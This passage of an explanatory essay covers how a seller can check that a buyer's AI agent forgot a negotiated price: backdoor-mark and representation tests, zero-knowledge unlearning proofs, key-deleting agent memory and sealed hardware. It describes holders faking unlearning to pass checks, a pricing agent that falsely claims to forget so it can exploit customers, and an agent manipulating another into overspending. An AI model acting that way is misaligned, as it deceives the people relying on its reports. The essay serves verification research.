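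They also depend heavily on the buyer's honesty. The answers have to come from the model that the buyer claims to have cleaned, and the buyer must treat the seller's questions like anybody else's. Sommer and colleagues allow for a holder that ignores the deletion request and tries to remove backdoors, but they explicitly assume it can't tell who is asking, and suggest anonymous communication systems to hide the asker's identity. Without that assumption, the 0.015% figure is meaningless, because a holder that imitates an honest one passes 99.84% of the time. They also acknowledge that the test doesn't cover stored copies.

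Even the mark's disappearance may not prove that the model has forgotten the seller's photographs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMS*, point out that the marked photographs and the unmarked ones are different data. If the buyer retrains from scratch without any of the seller's photographs, the model loses the influence of both. Because retraining is expensive, many companies would instead use *approximate unlearning*, which adjusts the existing weights. Under these methods, the model loses the marked examples considerably faster than the genuine ones, so the hit rate can fall to zero while the genuine photographs still affect the model.

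Wang and colleagues therefore put an identifying pattern into the genuine examples, without changing their labels, and train the model to encode it. This ties the test to the data the owner cares about. But the company holding the model has to adopt a special training procedure, and the scheme depends on the company having done that training honestly, even though it may lie about unlearning.

Planted marks are most convincing as a check for careless mistakes. Sommer and colleagues note that an honest company can use them to look for bugs in its own deletion process, where nobody has a reason to disguise the model's answers.

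### Looking inside the model

The main objection is that a dishonest holder can pass tests of a model's outputs and still keep the information. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued this in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu found that about 97% of false claims of unlearning passed, even though the models' internal representations had not changed.

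Zhou and colleagues conclude that a checker should examine how a model processes an input before it produces an answer. A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called its *representation* of the image. In their method, the company submits the models from before and after the deletion. The checker runs the same images through both and compares the representations, without needing the weights or a training log.

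The comparison uses four measures, each calculated separately for every image:

- *Activation route shift* looks at which numbers in the list are switched on and which are largest, and measures how far those sets differ between the two models.
- *Representation shift* treats the two lists as arrows in a space with many dimensions and measures the angle between them. The exact formula is one minus the cosine of the angle.
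- *Neighbourhood persistence gap* finds the ten reference images whose representations are closest to the image in each model, and measures how much the two groups differ. If six of the ten are the same, the groups contain 14 different images between them, and the score is 1 − 6/14, or about 0.57.
- *Manifold rank drop* measures whether the image now fits in less well among others with the same label. It ranks the image's closeness to its nearest match against the closeness typical in that model, and takes the fall in rank from the old model to the new one.

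An image can score high on one measure and low on another. For example, it may move very little and still get a new set of neighbours.

Any further training will shift representations somewhat, whether or not the company removed anything. The checker therefore also scores an equal number of images that the company was entitled to keep. When the request covers individual images, these *matched retained data* have the same mix of labels. For each measure *j*, the checker calculates the gap

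$$G_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in D_u} S_j(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in D_r'} S_j(x)$$

where *S* is an image's score, *D*ᵤ is the set of *n* images to be forgotten and *D*ᵣ′ is the matched set. A change that affects the whole model equally cancels out. Without the matched data, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 84.2% for requests to remove a whole class of images, and from 95.7% to 77.4% for individual images.

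Zhou and colleagues use a permutation test to determine how large a gap the checker should require. They pool the two sets of images, assign the labels "forgotten" and "retained" at random, and recalculate all four gaps. They repeat this 1,000 times to see how large the gaps get by chance. They express each gap in units of its own random variation and take the second largest of the four, so that a single outlier can't determine the result. The checker accepts the company's claim if the real second-largest value is higher than about 95% of the shuffled ones.

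This reverses the burden of proof in *Athena*, which starts by assuming that the company deleted the data and has the seller look for evidence against it. This test starts by assuming that nothing specific happened to these images, and the company passes only if its model shows evidence that something did. If this assumption is true and the two sets are otherwise statistically interchangeable, the company passes at most about 5% of the time.

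The experiments used two collections of everyday images, one of faces, and six unlearning methods, two of them based on retraining. Mean accuracy on genuine unlearning was 98.9% for whole classes and 94.9% for individual images, so the test would have rejected 1.1% and 5.1% of honest companies' claims. It also rejected 99.5% and 99.8% of the false claims that had mostly passed the output tests. On one of the smaller networks, the check took about four seconds, while preparing the reference models for membership inference took nearly six hours.

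Zhou and colleagues also tried cases in which the model had changed for the wrong reason. When they trained it further on the images it was supposed to forget, strengthening its memory of them, the test rejected 96.8% of the resulting claims of forgetting for classes and 92.9% for individual images. Partial deletion was harder to catch. A company that removed a quarter of the requested data passed only 6.8% of the time for classes and 3.7% for individual images, but one that removed three quarters and kept the rest passed 84.2% and 64.7% of the time.

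The test detects whether a model's treatment of certain images has changed in the way unlearning usually changes it. It doesn't compare the model with one that never saw the images, so a pass can't establish that nothing remains. Zhou and colleagues argue that faking the internal changes is not worthwhile, since the most direct way to do it is to carry out the unlearning first and then imitate the result. This removes the motive to cheat for a company that wants to save computing time. The argument is less persuasive for a company that wants to keep the data, because it could submit a properly cleaned model and keep the old one elsewhere.

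The evidence so far comes only from image classifiers. Zhou and colleagues leave generative models, the kind that would negotiate over a milling machine, to later work. Their method needs both models, so somebody must keep the version that still has the information until the check is over. It also assumes that the *runtime*, the software that runs the models, reports their representations faithfully. If the buyer's company controls that software, the seller is again relying on numbers the buyer chose to send.

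## The view that deletion can be proved by cryptography

Cryptographers offer the seller a way to avoid relying on numbers the buyer chose to send. They accept the conclusion of Thudi and colleagues that one can't tell from a finished model whether a record was removed, so they check how the buyer produced the model. The buyer runs an agreed deletion procedure and supplies a mathematical proof that it did so correctly. The seller can verify the proof without seeing the model or anybody else's data.

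Cryptographers have a different method for deleting stored memories. A holder that keeps its memories encrypted can delete one by destroying its encryption key. Every copy of the encrypted text then becomes unreadable, including backups the holder can't rewrite.

### Commitments and proofs

Proofs of unlearning depend on two tools. The first is a *commitment*, which fixes a piece of data without revealing it. A commitment usually uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs that produce the same string, so a company that publishes the hash of its training data today can't claim next month that it used other data. A good commitment also mixes in a random number. Otherwise, if the data were a secret price, the checker could find it by hashing every plausible figure and looking for a match.

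The other tool is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that someone did a computation correctly and reveals nothing else. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives the three requirements: an honest prover can convince the checker of a true statement, a dishonest prover can't convince the checker of a false one, and the checker learns only that the statement is true.

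To make such a proof, software first rewrites the computation as a list of small equations, each with one multiplication. Working out *e* = (*a* + *b*) × *c* takes one equation, while training even a tiny model takes millions. In one common design, the prover then packs the whole list into a single identity between polynomials:

$$U(x)\,V(x) - W(x) = H(x)\,t(x)$$

The prover builds *U*, *V* and *W* from its private numbers. The fixed polynomial *t* equals zero at one point for each equation, and a suitable *H* exists only if every equation holds. The checker tests the identity at a random value of *x*, chosen from more than 10⁷⁵ possibilities. Two different polynomials of degree ten million agree at ten million points at most, so a false claim has practically no chance of passing.

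### Proving that a model was updated without a record

Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, turned these tools into a protocol for deletion requests. Suppose the buyer's company trains a model on messages from several sellers. The protocol runs as follows:

1. The company and the sellers agree on three programs, which set up the model, train it and unlearn records. Any random choices come from a fixed seed, so each program has only one correct output.
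2. The company publishes hashes of the model, of the list of training records and of a list of deleted records. Both lists start empty.
3. Each time the company adds records, it publishes new hashes and a proof. The proof shows that the company got the new model by running the agreed training program on those records, and that none of them was on the deleted list.
4. When a seller requests deletion, the company moves the record's hash from the training list to the deleted list and runs the unlearning program. It proves that it ran the program correctly, that the two lists have no record in common, and that it took nothing off the deleted list.
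5. The company shows the seller that its record is on the deleted list. Since the lists don't overlap, the record isn't in the training data.

Without step 3, the company could unlearn the record from a model unrelated to its real training data. The deleted list can only grow, which stops the company from quietly restoring a record later, but only if somebody checks every later update. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest that users could leave these checks to an auditor they trust. They prove that a company can't show a deletion and later restore the same record unless it breaks the hash function or the proof system.

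However, "the same record" has a narrow meaning here, because each record includes the identifier of the user who supplied it. A company could invent a user and add the price again under that name. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem aside because an honest user might have supplied the same data.

They also do not cover which model answers customers. A company could follow all five steps with one model and serve another. To rule that out, it would have to prove that each answer came from the committed model. Balan and colleagues describe a system that can produce such proofs for GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

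A valid proof can also certify a weak procedure. The protocol accepts approximate unlearning as well as full retraining. One approximate method, *amnesiac unlearning*, stores the change that each record made to the weights and later subtracts it:

$$\theta' = \theta - \sum_{e}\Delta_{e,d^*}$$

Here θ stands for the weights, and Δ for the change that record *d*\* caused during pass *e* through the data. Suppose the seller's record raised a weight from 1.0 to 1.3, and the next record then raised it to 1.5. Without the seller's record, the next one might have raised the weight from 1.0 to 1.4, because a record's effect depends on the weight's current value. Subtracting 0.3 from 1.5 gives 1.2, not the 1.4 that a model never exposed to the seller's record would have had. Some of the record's influence would remain even if the company could prove that it did this subtraction perfectly.

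### Masking records

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, leave the committed dataset as it is and give each record a hidden bit, 1 for keep and 0 for forget. The company commits to the bits and retrains with the average gradient

$$\frac{\sum_i b_i\, g_i}{\sum_i b_i}$$

where *b* is a record's bit and *g* its gradient. With three records whose gradients are 2, 4 and 6, forgetting the third changes the average from 4 to 3. In later rounds, the proof combines the old bits with the new ones so that a zero always stays zero.

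This has some practical advantages. The hidden bits conceal how many records the company deleted, which Eisenhofer and colleagues' public lists reveal. A mask can also cover a single field, so the seller could ask the company to forget the price but keep the delivery date. And because the list of equations never changes, the company doesn't have to prepare the proof system again for each request.

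Wang and colleagues also point out that a proof of training doesn't by itself prevent forging. If a company picks retraining batches that imitate the old updates, every step is correct and the proof is valid, but the record still influences the model.

Wang and colleagues propose taking the choice of batches away from the company. A *verifiable random function* produces numbers that look random and a proof that the company didn't pick them. With 1,024 records, one of them deleted, and batches of ten, a company that can choose freely has about 3.3 × 10²³ batches to search. If the random function assigns the batches, the company gets about 103 in each pass through the data. They conclude that this makes forging far less likely, but they couldn't calculate the remaining probability.

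Near-duplicates are harder to deal with. If the seller's broker emailed the same figure to the buyer, the email may have almost the same gradient as the seller's message, and random batches don't help. Wang and colleagues' protocol can require the company to prove whether any record's gradient lies within a set distance of the deleted record's. They don't settle what the company should do about a match. Deleting the broker's email could infringe the broker's rights, and malicious sellers could use deletion requests to remove other people's data from a model.

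### The sizes reached so far

Eisenhofer and colleagues tested their protocol on a server with 256 GB of memory. Proving the training of a linear regression on 100 records with ten features each took 4 minutes 32 seconds. Proving the deletion of ten records took 4 minutes 58 seconds with retraining, 2 minutes 18 seconds with amnesiac unlearning, and 53 seconds with a method that trains the model in reverse on the deleted records. Proving the training of a neural network with four hidden neurons and about 50 weights took 24 minutes.

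Wang and colleagues used an ordinary desktop processor and a different proof system. Proving one training step on 50 records took 0.94 seconds for a network with four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs. Checking the proof took 0.2 seconds, and the proof was 192 bytes. Proving time grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a million steps would take about 11 days to prove.

Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025), in *ZK-APEX*, reached a much larger model by not proving any training at all. In their setting, a company distributes a model to phones, each phone adapts its copy to its owner, and the company later wants every phone to remove certain training data. The company is therefore the checker and the phones are the holders. The company first estimates how much worse the model would do on the unwanted data if it set each weight θ to zero:

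$$S_i = -g_i\,\theta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,c_i\,\theta_i^2$$

Here *g* is the gradient on the unwanted data and *c* is the curvature, which measures how quickly that gradient changes. The company publishes a list of the highest-scoring 4% of weights in the layers it targets. Each phone sets these weights to zero and adjusts the others to preserve accuracy on its owner's data. The best adjustment is the solution to a set of linear equations, so the phone only has to prove that its adjustment satisfies them, not how it found it.

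Maheri and colleagues tried this on an image classifier with about 86 million weights. Accuracy on the unwanted images fell from 89.5% to 50.2%, almost the same as the 50.1% of a model retrained without them. Accuracy on the owner's images fell only from 81.0% to 80.9%. The proof took about two hours and 0.7 GB of memory to make, and ten minutes to check. They estimate that proving a full retraining would take 25 million hours, or nearly 2,900 years. They also tested how well the method works on a language model with 125 million weights, but give no proving times for it.

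The faster method gives a weaker guarantee. The proof shows that the phone zeroed the listed weights and made the prescribed adjustment, but not that these changes made the model forget. Maheri and colleagues test for forgetting separately, using accuracy figures and membership inference. They also accept that the old model may remain on the phone, and guarantee only that every later answer comes from the committed new model.

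| What the holder proves | Model | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 100 records (Eisenhofer and colleagues) | Neural network, about 50 weights | 24 minutes |
| One training step on 50 records (Wang and colleagues) | Neural network, about 40 weights | 0.94 seconds |
| One training step on 64 records (zkDL, reviewed by Balan and colleagues) | Neural network, 10 million weights | Under a second |
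| Zeroing and adjusting weights (Maheri and colleagues) | Image classifier, about 86 million weights | 2 hours |
| Full retraining, estimated (Maheri and colleagues) | The same image classifier | 25 million hours |

The largest language models of published size have around a trillion weights, 100,000 times as many as the zkDL network. If proving time grew in proportion, proving one training step on 64 records would take about a day, and training such a model takes many steps on much larger batches. Balan and colleagues judged in early 2025 that proofs of training had become feasible for useful but limited models. They knew of no system that could prove every stage from the raw data to the model's answer.

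Secrecy is another obstacle for frontier companies. These proofs can hide the weights and the data, but the list of equations reveals the model's architecture. Balan and colleagues suggest that a regulator could check the proof in private and issue a certificate.

The small proofs might still be useful to a seller. The buyer's company may well predict sellers' minimum prices with a linear regression on a hundred past deals, and Eisenhofer and colleagues can already prove a deletion from a model of that size in a few minutes. But the proof would cover only the regression, not the seller's original message or the notes the company's agent wrote about it.

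### Destroying a key instead of a memory

*Cryptographic erasure* deals with stored copies. The holder encrypts each message under its own key and, when asked to forget the message, destroys the key. This works well for ordinary files but less well for an AI agent, which reads the message, writes new memories from it and encrypts those under other keys.

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user, Alice, who mentions on Monday that her door code has changed. Her assistant saves the code as a separate fact and summarises the day's messages that evening. On Tuesday, it reads the summary while writing a weekly profile. If Alice then asks the assistant to forget her message and it destroys only the message's encryption key, the code may remain in the summary, the fact and the profile.

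Their system, Linera, makes the key of each memory depend on the keys of its *parents*, the items it came from. An original message gets its key from a master secret *S* and the message's random tag *t*. A derived memory gets its key by hashing its parents' keys together with a value of its own:

$$k_{\text{message}} = F(S,t)$$

$$k_{\text{derived}} = \text{Hash}\big(k_{p_1},\dots,k_{p_m},F(S,t)\big)$$

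Calculating the key to Alice's weekly profile therefore requires the key to the summary, which requires the key to her message. Once the message's key is gone, nobody can calculate any of the others, so the agent doesn't need to find the summary, the fact, the profile or their backups. Each derived memory also has its own value in the formula, so Alice can ask the agent to forget a wrong fact without losing the message it came from.

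The system has to destroy one message's key and still be able to calculate all the others. It does this with a *puncturable* function, which arranges random numbers in a tree with the master secret at the top. Hashing the master secret with a 0 gives one child and hashing it with a 1 gives another, and so on down to the keys at the bottom. With tags of three bits, there are eight keys, from 000 to 111. To destroy key 010, the system discards the numbers on the path down to it (the master secret, 0, 01 and 010) and keeps their siblings 1, 00 and 011. It can still calculate four keys from 1 and two from 00, and 011 is itself a key, so it keeps the other seven. Hashing can't be reversed, so nobody can learn anything about 010 from the numbers that remain. Linera uses tags of 32 bits, and each deletion adds at most 1,280 bytes to what it has to store.

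The search index needs the same protection because someone can recover much of a text from its embedding. Linera keeps embeddings in encrypted groups. The key to each group depends on the keys of all its members, so forgetting one member makes every old copy of the group unreadable. The system decrypts the group just before the deletion and rebuilds it without the forgotten memories.

### Recording the parents

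All this depends on knowing which items a memory came from. Ameur and colleagues cautiously count everything in the model's context window when it wrote the memory as a parent, whether or not the model used it.

A short lemma justifies the rule. A model's output is a function of its context, its weights and its random choices. If neither Alice's message nor anything written from it was in the context, the new memory can't depend on the message through the context. Repeating this argument for each memory, in the order the agent wrote them, shows that every memory outside the message's family tree is independent of what the message contained.

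The lemma assumes that the original messages are independent of one another. Ameur and colleagues name three limits that no storage system can remove. The model's weights may already contain the information. Another message may repeat it, so if Alice mentions her code twice, forgetting one mention isn't enough. Somebody may also have copied the data out of the system before the deletion request.

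The software also has to see the model's whole prompt, because a tool that reads memories by another route would leave gaps in the record. The family tree isn't encrypted, so after a deletion an attacker can still see that a forgotten message existed and how many memories came from it.

### What an attacker recovered

Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets, including door codes, in ten very long conversations from the public benchmark LoCoMo. After each session, a language model with 7 billion weights read the conversation and three earlier memories, then wrote a summary and up to eight facts as new memories. It copied 60 of the 71 secrets word for word into at least one of these new memories.

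The experimenters then had each system forget the 71 messages and gave an attacker every file and all the current keys. The attacker searched the readable memories and the raw bytes of the files for each secret. It also tried to identify the true sentence among 99 decoys by its embedding, and looked for derived memories that still mentioned the subject.

| Method | Secrets recovered, session summaries | Secrets recovered, four-message windows |
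|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 | 70 |
| One key per memory | 67 | 69 |
| Linera, counting only the three likeliest parents | 13 | 0 |
| Linera, counting the whole context as parents | 0 | 0 |

These counts include partial recoveries, such as a surviving mention of "door code" without the number. With one key per memory, the attacker could read the exact secret in 60 of the 67 cases. In all 13 recoveries in the third row, the attacker recovered only the subject. These recoveries show that guessing which items influenced a memory isn't safe enough, because the guess sometimes missed the message that the model had included in a summary.

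### The price in lost memories

The cautious rule also destroys memories that had nothing to do with the secret. A derived memory survives only if the agent keeps every original message behind it. If *f* messages stand behind it and users ask the agent to forget a random share *p* of all messages, the chance of survival is

$$(1-p)^f$$

With *p* = 1% and *f* = 130, the agent keeps 0.99¹³⁰, or about 27%, of such memories and loses the other 73%. With *f* = 4, it loses only about 4%.

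It is normal for a memory to have as many as 130 messages behind it when an agent reads its own summaries, because each summary brings in all the messages behind it. In the ten conversations, the average was 181.5 messages, and forgetting 1% of messages destroyed 73.0% of the derived memories. The formula gives 84% if every memory has exactly 181.5 messages behind it. Ameur and colleagues got 77.2% by applying it to the actual distribution of message counts, which includes early memories with few messages behind them.

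The remedy is to let the model see less when it writes. When it extracted facts from four messages at a time and read no earlier memories, the average number of messages behind a memory fell to 3.8, and so did the percentage of memories lost. The agent can also rewrite the lost memories from the messages that remain. Ameur and colleagues scored the model's answers to questions about the conversations on a scale of 0 to 100, by how closely the words matched the correct answers:

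| | Nothing forgotten | 1% of messages forgotten | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session summaries | 27.8 | 13.8 | 27.9 |
| Four-message windows | 31.8 | 30.7 | 31.8 |

The model gave better answers with the four-message windows, even before any deletion. It also copied 68 secrets word for word instead of 60, so an agent that uses these windows without Linera would leak slightly more.

Existing products would need some changes. Ameur and colleagues connected Linera to mem0, an open-source memory system that shows its model the last ten messages whenever it writes. In a test with 60 messages, forgetting the secrets left only 3 of 130 memories, though the attacker found no secrets. The cryptography itself is fast. A deletion took about nine milliseconds in a store of a million items where every memory came directly from original messages.

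### Whether the old key is gone

Ameur and colleagues write that the operator of such a memory can show that "no key exists, anywhere" that would decrypt a forgotten message. Their proof supports a weaker claim, because it assumes that the attacker never saw the master secret before the deletion and gets only what is left of it afterwards. The proof therefore covers a thief who steals the server after the deletion, or an investigator who seizes it then, but not the buyer's company, which has had the master secret from the start.

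The original master secret is a single 32-byte number, and a company that keeps a copy can still read everything it was supposed to forget. The seller, connected only over a network, can't tell whether the company has kept one. A zero-knowledge proof wouldn't help, because it could show that the company correctly calculated the new secret from the old one, but not that it kept no copy of the old one. A company could also keep a copy by accident, if last night's backup includes the file with the master secret.

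Linera does make the seller's problem much smaller. Leaving aside the limits on the lemma, the seller needs evidence about one small secret instead of every database, index and backup that might contain the price. Ameur and colleagues suggest keeping that secret in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them internally. The seller would then have to trust that the secret never left the device and that the device erased it.

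## The view that sealed hardware makes forgetting credible

A hardware security module keeps one small key out of its owner's reach. Supporters of sealed hardware want to do the same with a whole negotiation by running both agents inside a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a sealed area of a chip whose contents the machine's owner is not meant to read or alter. The buyer's company would never hold the $41,000 figure in readable form, so it would have nothing to copy or delete.

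A TEE also lets the seller's agent check the program before revealing anything, whereas a deletion proof comes after the price is revealed, when the buyer may already have a copy. The agent is therefore verifying that the program will not retain the price, so the method cannot help with a price that the buyer has already received by ordinary email.

### What the chip signs

Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, reviewed a Google service for the security firm NCC Group and described how such chips work. The processor encrypts the sealed area's memory and keeps out the rest of the machine, including the software that manages it. It can also produce an *attestation*, a signed statement of which program is running inside. For the milling machine, the procedure might go like this:

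1. The two companies agree on a program to run the negotiation. The seller, or an expert it trusts, reads the code and calculates its hash, which serves as a fingerprint.
2. A server loads the program into a TEE, and the chip calculates the fingerprint of what it has loaded.
3. The program creates a pair of encryption keys. Anyone may have the public key, which encrypts messages. The private key, which decrypts them, stays in the TEE.
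4. The seller's agent sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprint, the public key and that number.
5. The seller's agent checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer. It also checks that the fingerprint matches the code from step 1, that the random number is its own (otherwise the report could be an old one), and that the chip has the latest security updates.
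6. The seller's agent encrypts the price with the public key and sends it.

The signature shows only that a genuine chip is running a program with that fingerprint, and that nothing else can decrypt the message. Whether the program forgets depends on its code, so somebody has to read it. The seller would want code that keeps the price only in memory, releases either an agreed price or "no deal", and erases its memory and its private key at the end. Erasing the key matters because the buyer's company could have recorded the encrypted message on its way in.

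Reading the code is not enough if the agents inside are language models, because nobody can predict everything they will write. The buyer's agent might include the price in a polite closing message. A safer design wraps the agents in ordinary code that outputs either a single number or nothing.

Even a single number reveals some information. If the buyer gives its agent a budget of $40,000 and the talks fail, the buyer learns that the seller probably wants more. If the buyer then returned with $500 more each time, it would end up buying for about $41,000. The seller can limit the number of sessions, but somebody outside the TEE has to count them, because the agents inside have forgotten the earlier ones.

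The method slows models only slightly. Schlegel and Sun cite measurements in which the protections on NVIDIA's Hopper chips slowed language models by no more than 7%.

### Arrow's disclosure paradox

Ideas are hard to sell because a buyer can't judge an idea without seeing it, and after seeing it no longer needs to pay for it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962, and inventors often respond by keeping their ideas secret.

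In *NDAI*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose TEEs as a remedy. The title combines AI with NDA, the non-disclosure agreement that companies sign before sharing secrets. An inventor can enforce an ordinary NDA only after someone misuses the idea, and then has to notice the misuse, prove it and sue. In the proposed scheme, the inventor and the investor each send an AI agent into a TEE. The inventor's agent shows the idea to the investor's agent, which assesses it, and the two bargain over a price. If both accept, the program running in the TEE releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either agent withdraws, or time runs out, the program deletes the session.

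Stephenson and colleagues considered having the inventor use zero-knowledge proofs instead, which would prove facts about the idea without revealing it. They objected that the buyer has to know what to ask. A buyer who wants a forklift might ask for proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds, and find after paying that it has bought an elephant. An agent that sees the whole idea would not make that mistake.

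### How the agents split the gain

Suppose an engineer has designed a cutting head that would be worth $100,000 to a manufacturer. Working alone, the engineer could earn $40,000 from it. Without a TEE, the manufacturer could copy the drawings as soon as it saw them. The engineer expects this and keeps the drawings private, earning $40,000 while the manufacturer gets nothing.

With a TEE, the engineer can safely show the drawings. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents choose the price by a standard rule called the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. If *v* is the value of the idea, α the fraction of it that the engineer could earn alone, and *P* the price, the agents maximise

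$$(P-\alpha v)(v-P)$$

which gives

$$P=\frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,v$$

Here α is 0.4, so the price is $70,000. The engineer gets $30,000 more than by working alone, and the manufacturer gains the same amount.

### How valuable a secret the hardware can protect

This result assumes that nobody breaks the TEE. Stephenson and colleagues accept that a company running TEEs might break its own if the secret were valuable enough. Their answer is to divide the secret among several providers, so that at least *k* of them have to collude to read it. If *q* is the probability that the colluders get caught and *C* is what each would then lose, collusion doesn't pay as long as

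$$(1-q)\,\frac{v}{k}\le q\,C \quad\text{or}\quad v\le\frac{k\,q}{1-q}\,C$$

In their example, any three of five providers can reconstruct the secret. They give a provider acting alone a 0.5% chance of getting caught, and three acting together about a 4.4% chance, because conspiracies are easier to notice. They estimate *C* at $7.5 billion, which is each provider's share of the value of the whole TEE business. With these numbers, the limit is about $1 billion.

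An inventor whose idea exceeds the limit can still disclose part of it, but only if the idea divides neatly into parts. Suppose an idea is worth $1.5 billion and the inventor could earn 40% of its value alone. The inventor reveals the part worth $1 billion, receives $700 million for it, and earns $200 million from the rest. The total of $900 million is less than the $1.05 billion from full disclosure, but more than the $600 million from disclosing nothing.

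Stephenson and colleagues call their assumptions somewhat ad hoc. With the same figures and a single provider, the limit is about $38 million, far more than the $9,000 of bargaining room in the milling-machine sale. But the calculation applies only to a thief with a TEE business to lose, and a buyer that keeps the server in its own building has none. And if one breach would expose the secrets of thousands of customers, the combined value of those secrets has to stay below the limit.

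### Budget caps for agents that make mistakes

AI agents also make errors when they bargain. The investor can limit the damage by giving its agent a fixed budget. Suppose an idea is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100,000 to the investor, and the right price is always 60% of that value. The investor's agent misses the right price by a random amount in either direction. The inventor's agent refuses if the offer is too low, and the budget limits how much the investor can overpay if it is too high.

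With no budget, the investor gains on average as long as the errors stay within $40,000 either way. With a budget of $60,000, the right price for the most valuable idea, the investor can tolerate errors of up to $60,000. The budget doesn't prevent every loss. An idea worth $50,000 should cost $30,000, and an error of $50,000 would raise that to $80,000. The budget limits the price to $60,000, which is still $10,000 more than the idea is worth. Half of all deals also fail, because half of the errors make the price too low.

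The errors in this model are random, but an inventor's agent might learn to persuade the investor's agent to spend its whole budget. The investor would then pay $60,000 every time for ideas worth $50,000 on average, and would do better not to take part.

### Forgetting as a move that others can see

Schlegel and Sun show that forgetting can also change how other people behave towards an agent. Game theory usually assumes *perfect recall*, meaning players remember everything they have seen and done. Schlegel and Sun add an imaginary pill that makes a player permanently forget certain information. The player remembers taking the pill, and the other players see them take it. For software agents, a TEE would serve as the pill.

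In one of their games, which they credit to the computer engineer Wei Dai, an agent sells one-day passes to a database, and the same customer comes on two consecutive days. A pass is worth the same amount to the customer on both days. The agent doesn't know this amount, which is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100.

An agent that remembers the customer charges $30 on the first day. If the customer buys, the agent infers that the passes are worth a lot to this customer and charges $60 on the second day. Otherwise it charges $30 again. Customers can see this coming. One who values a pass at $55 gains $25 by buying on the first day, but then finds the second pass too expensive. Waiting and buying on the second day brings the same $25. In equilibrium, everyone who values a pass at less than $60 turns down the first offer. Of all customers, 40% buy on both days, 30% buy only on the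 second and 30% never buy, so average revenue is

$$0.4\times(30+60)+0.3\times 30+0.3\times 0=45$$

An agent that forgets the customer overnight has no reason to change its price. It charges $50 each day. Customers have no reason to hold back, and half of them buy on both days:

$$0.5\times(50+50)=50$$

The agent earns $5 more by forgetting, but customers can end up worse off. One who values a pass at $80 gains $60 over the two days when the agent forgets, compared with $70 when it remembers.

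The extra $5 depends on customers knowing that the agent forgets. Suppose the agent only claims to forget, and customers believe it. Half of them buy at $50 on the first day. The agent secretly remembers who refused, infers that they value a pass at less than $50, and offers them one for $25 the next day. Half of those customers accept, which raises average revenue to $56.25 and gives the agent a motive to lie.

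Customers who suspect a lie will start refusing. A customer who values a pass at $60 gains $20 by buying at $50 on both days, but $35 by refusing once and then paying $25. An unsupported promise to forget is therefore not credible in this game. If the customer's agent could check an attestation before the first purchase, the promise would be credible, as long as the seller's payment records didn't identify the customer anyway.

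In another of the games, a buyer and a seller haggle over a rug. Each pretends to be too stubborn to give way, and they waste time until one of them concedes. If the buyer takes a pill that erases all memory of how long the haggling has lasted, the seller can't hope to wear the buyer down, so the seller concedes. This works only if the seller knows the buyer has taken the pill.

Some uses of forgetting would protect the person who gives the information. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical AI system that looks for blood donors. People may not want to tell it their HIV status unless its designers have made it delete what it learns about anyone it turns down. But forgetting makes an agent's decisions harder to plan. Finding even a nearly optimal strategy for a forgetful agent is computationally intractable in general,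 so Tewolde and colleagues tested methods for finding reasonably good ones.

### Services that already promise this

Several large companies now run AI models in sealed hardware for ordinary consumers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes one such service, introduced in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested software fingerprint appears in a public log can read it. Apple can add fingerprints to the log but can't remove them without detection. It also promises to publish the software behind each one within 90 days.

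If Apple ran a version of its software that kept copies of requests, it would have to put that version on record, or users' phones would refuse to connect. But outside researchers might not see the software for up to 90 days.

Apple designed the servers to forget even when something goes wrong. The servers delete each request after replying. They have no general-purpose log, and Apple's engineers cannot log in remotely. Each server encrypts its disk with a random key that it loses at every restart, so restarting the server is a form of cryptographic erasure.

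Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an early assessment by a security firm, pointed out that Apple can keep this promise only if the servers just run finished models, because training models on the requests would mean retaining data. Apple's announcement mentioned only running models.

In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new servers use Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip, while Apple keeps control of the software. Attestation for any component that could leak users' data depends on at least two independent manufacturers. Apple planned to phase in all the protections during a preview that summer. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple made the host software open source so that outsiders can inspect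 it. Apple also publishes reports from an independent examination of the service, including one for a period that ended in April 2026.

WhatsApp has a similar service for tasks such as summarising unread messages. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) says that using it must be optional. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), the internet company Cloudflare keeps the log, which covers both the programs and the prompts given to the language model. Including the prompts is sensible, because a new prompt can change what a model does with a message even if the program stays the same. Another company, Fastly, passes on the requests so that Meta can't see who sent them.

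Google's Private AI Compute, launched in 2025, lets users check less. The user's phone encrypts the request with a public key built into the app, without examining the attestation itself. One of Google's own systems decides which servers may use the matching private key. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the design protects users well against a rogue employee. Google as an organisation could still approve a modified server that sent copies elsewhere. In a technical brief, Google describes an outside audit as a first step and plans to allow more independent verification later.

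| Service | Main chips | Who checks the attestation | Who publishes the fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, own data centres | Apple | The user's device | Apple |
| Apple, Google's data centres | Intel, NVIDIA, Google | The user's device | Apple |
| WhatsApp | AMD, NVIDIA | The user's app | Cloudflare |
| Google | AMD, Google | Google | Google |

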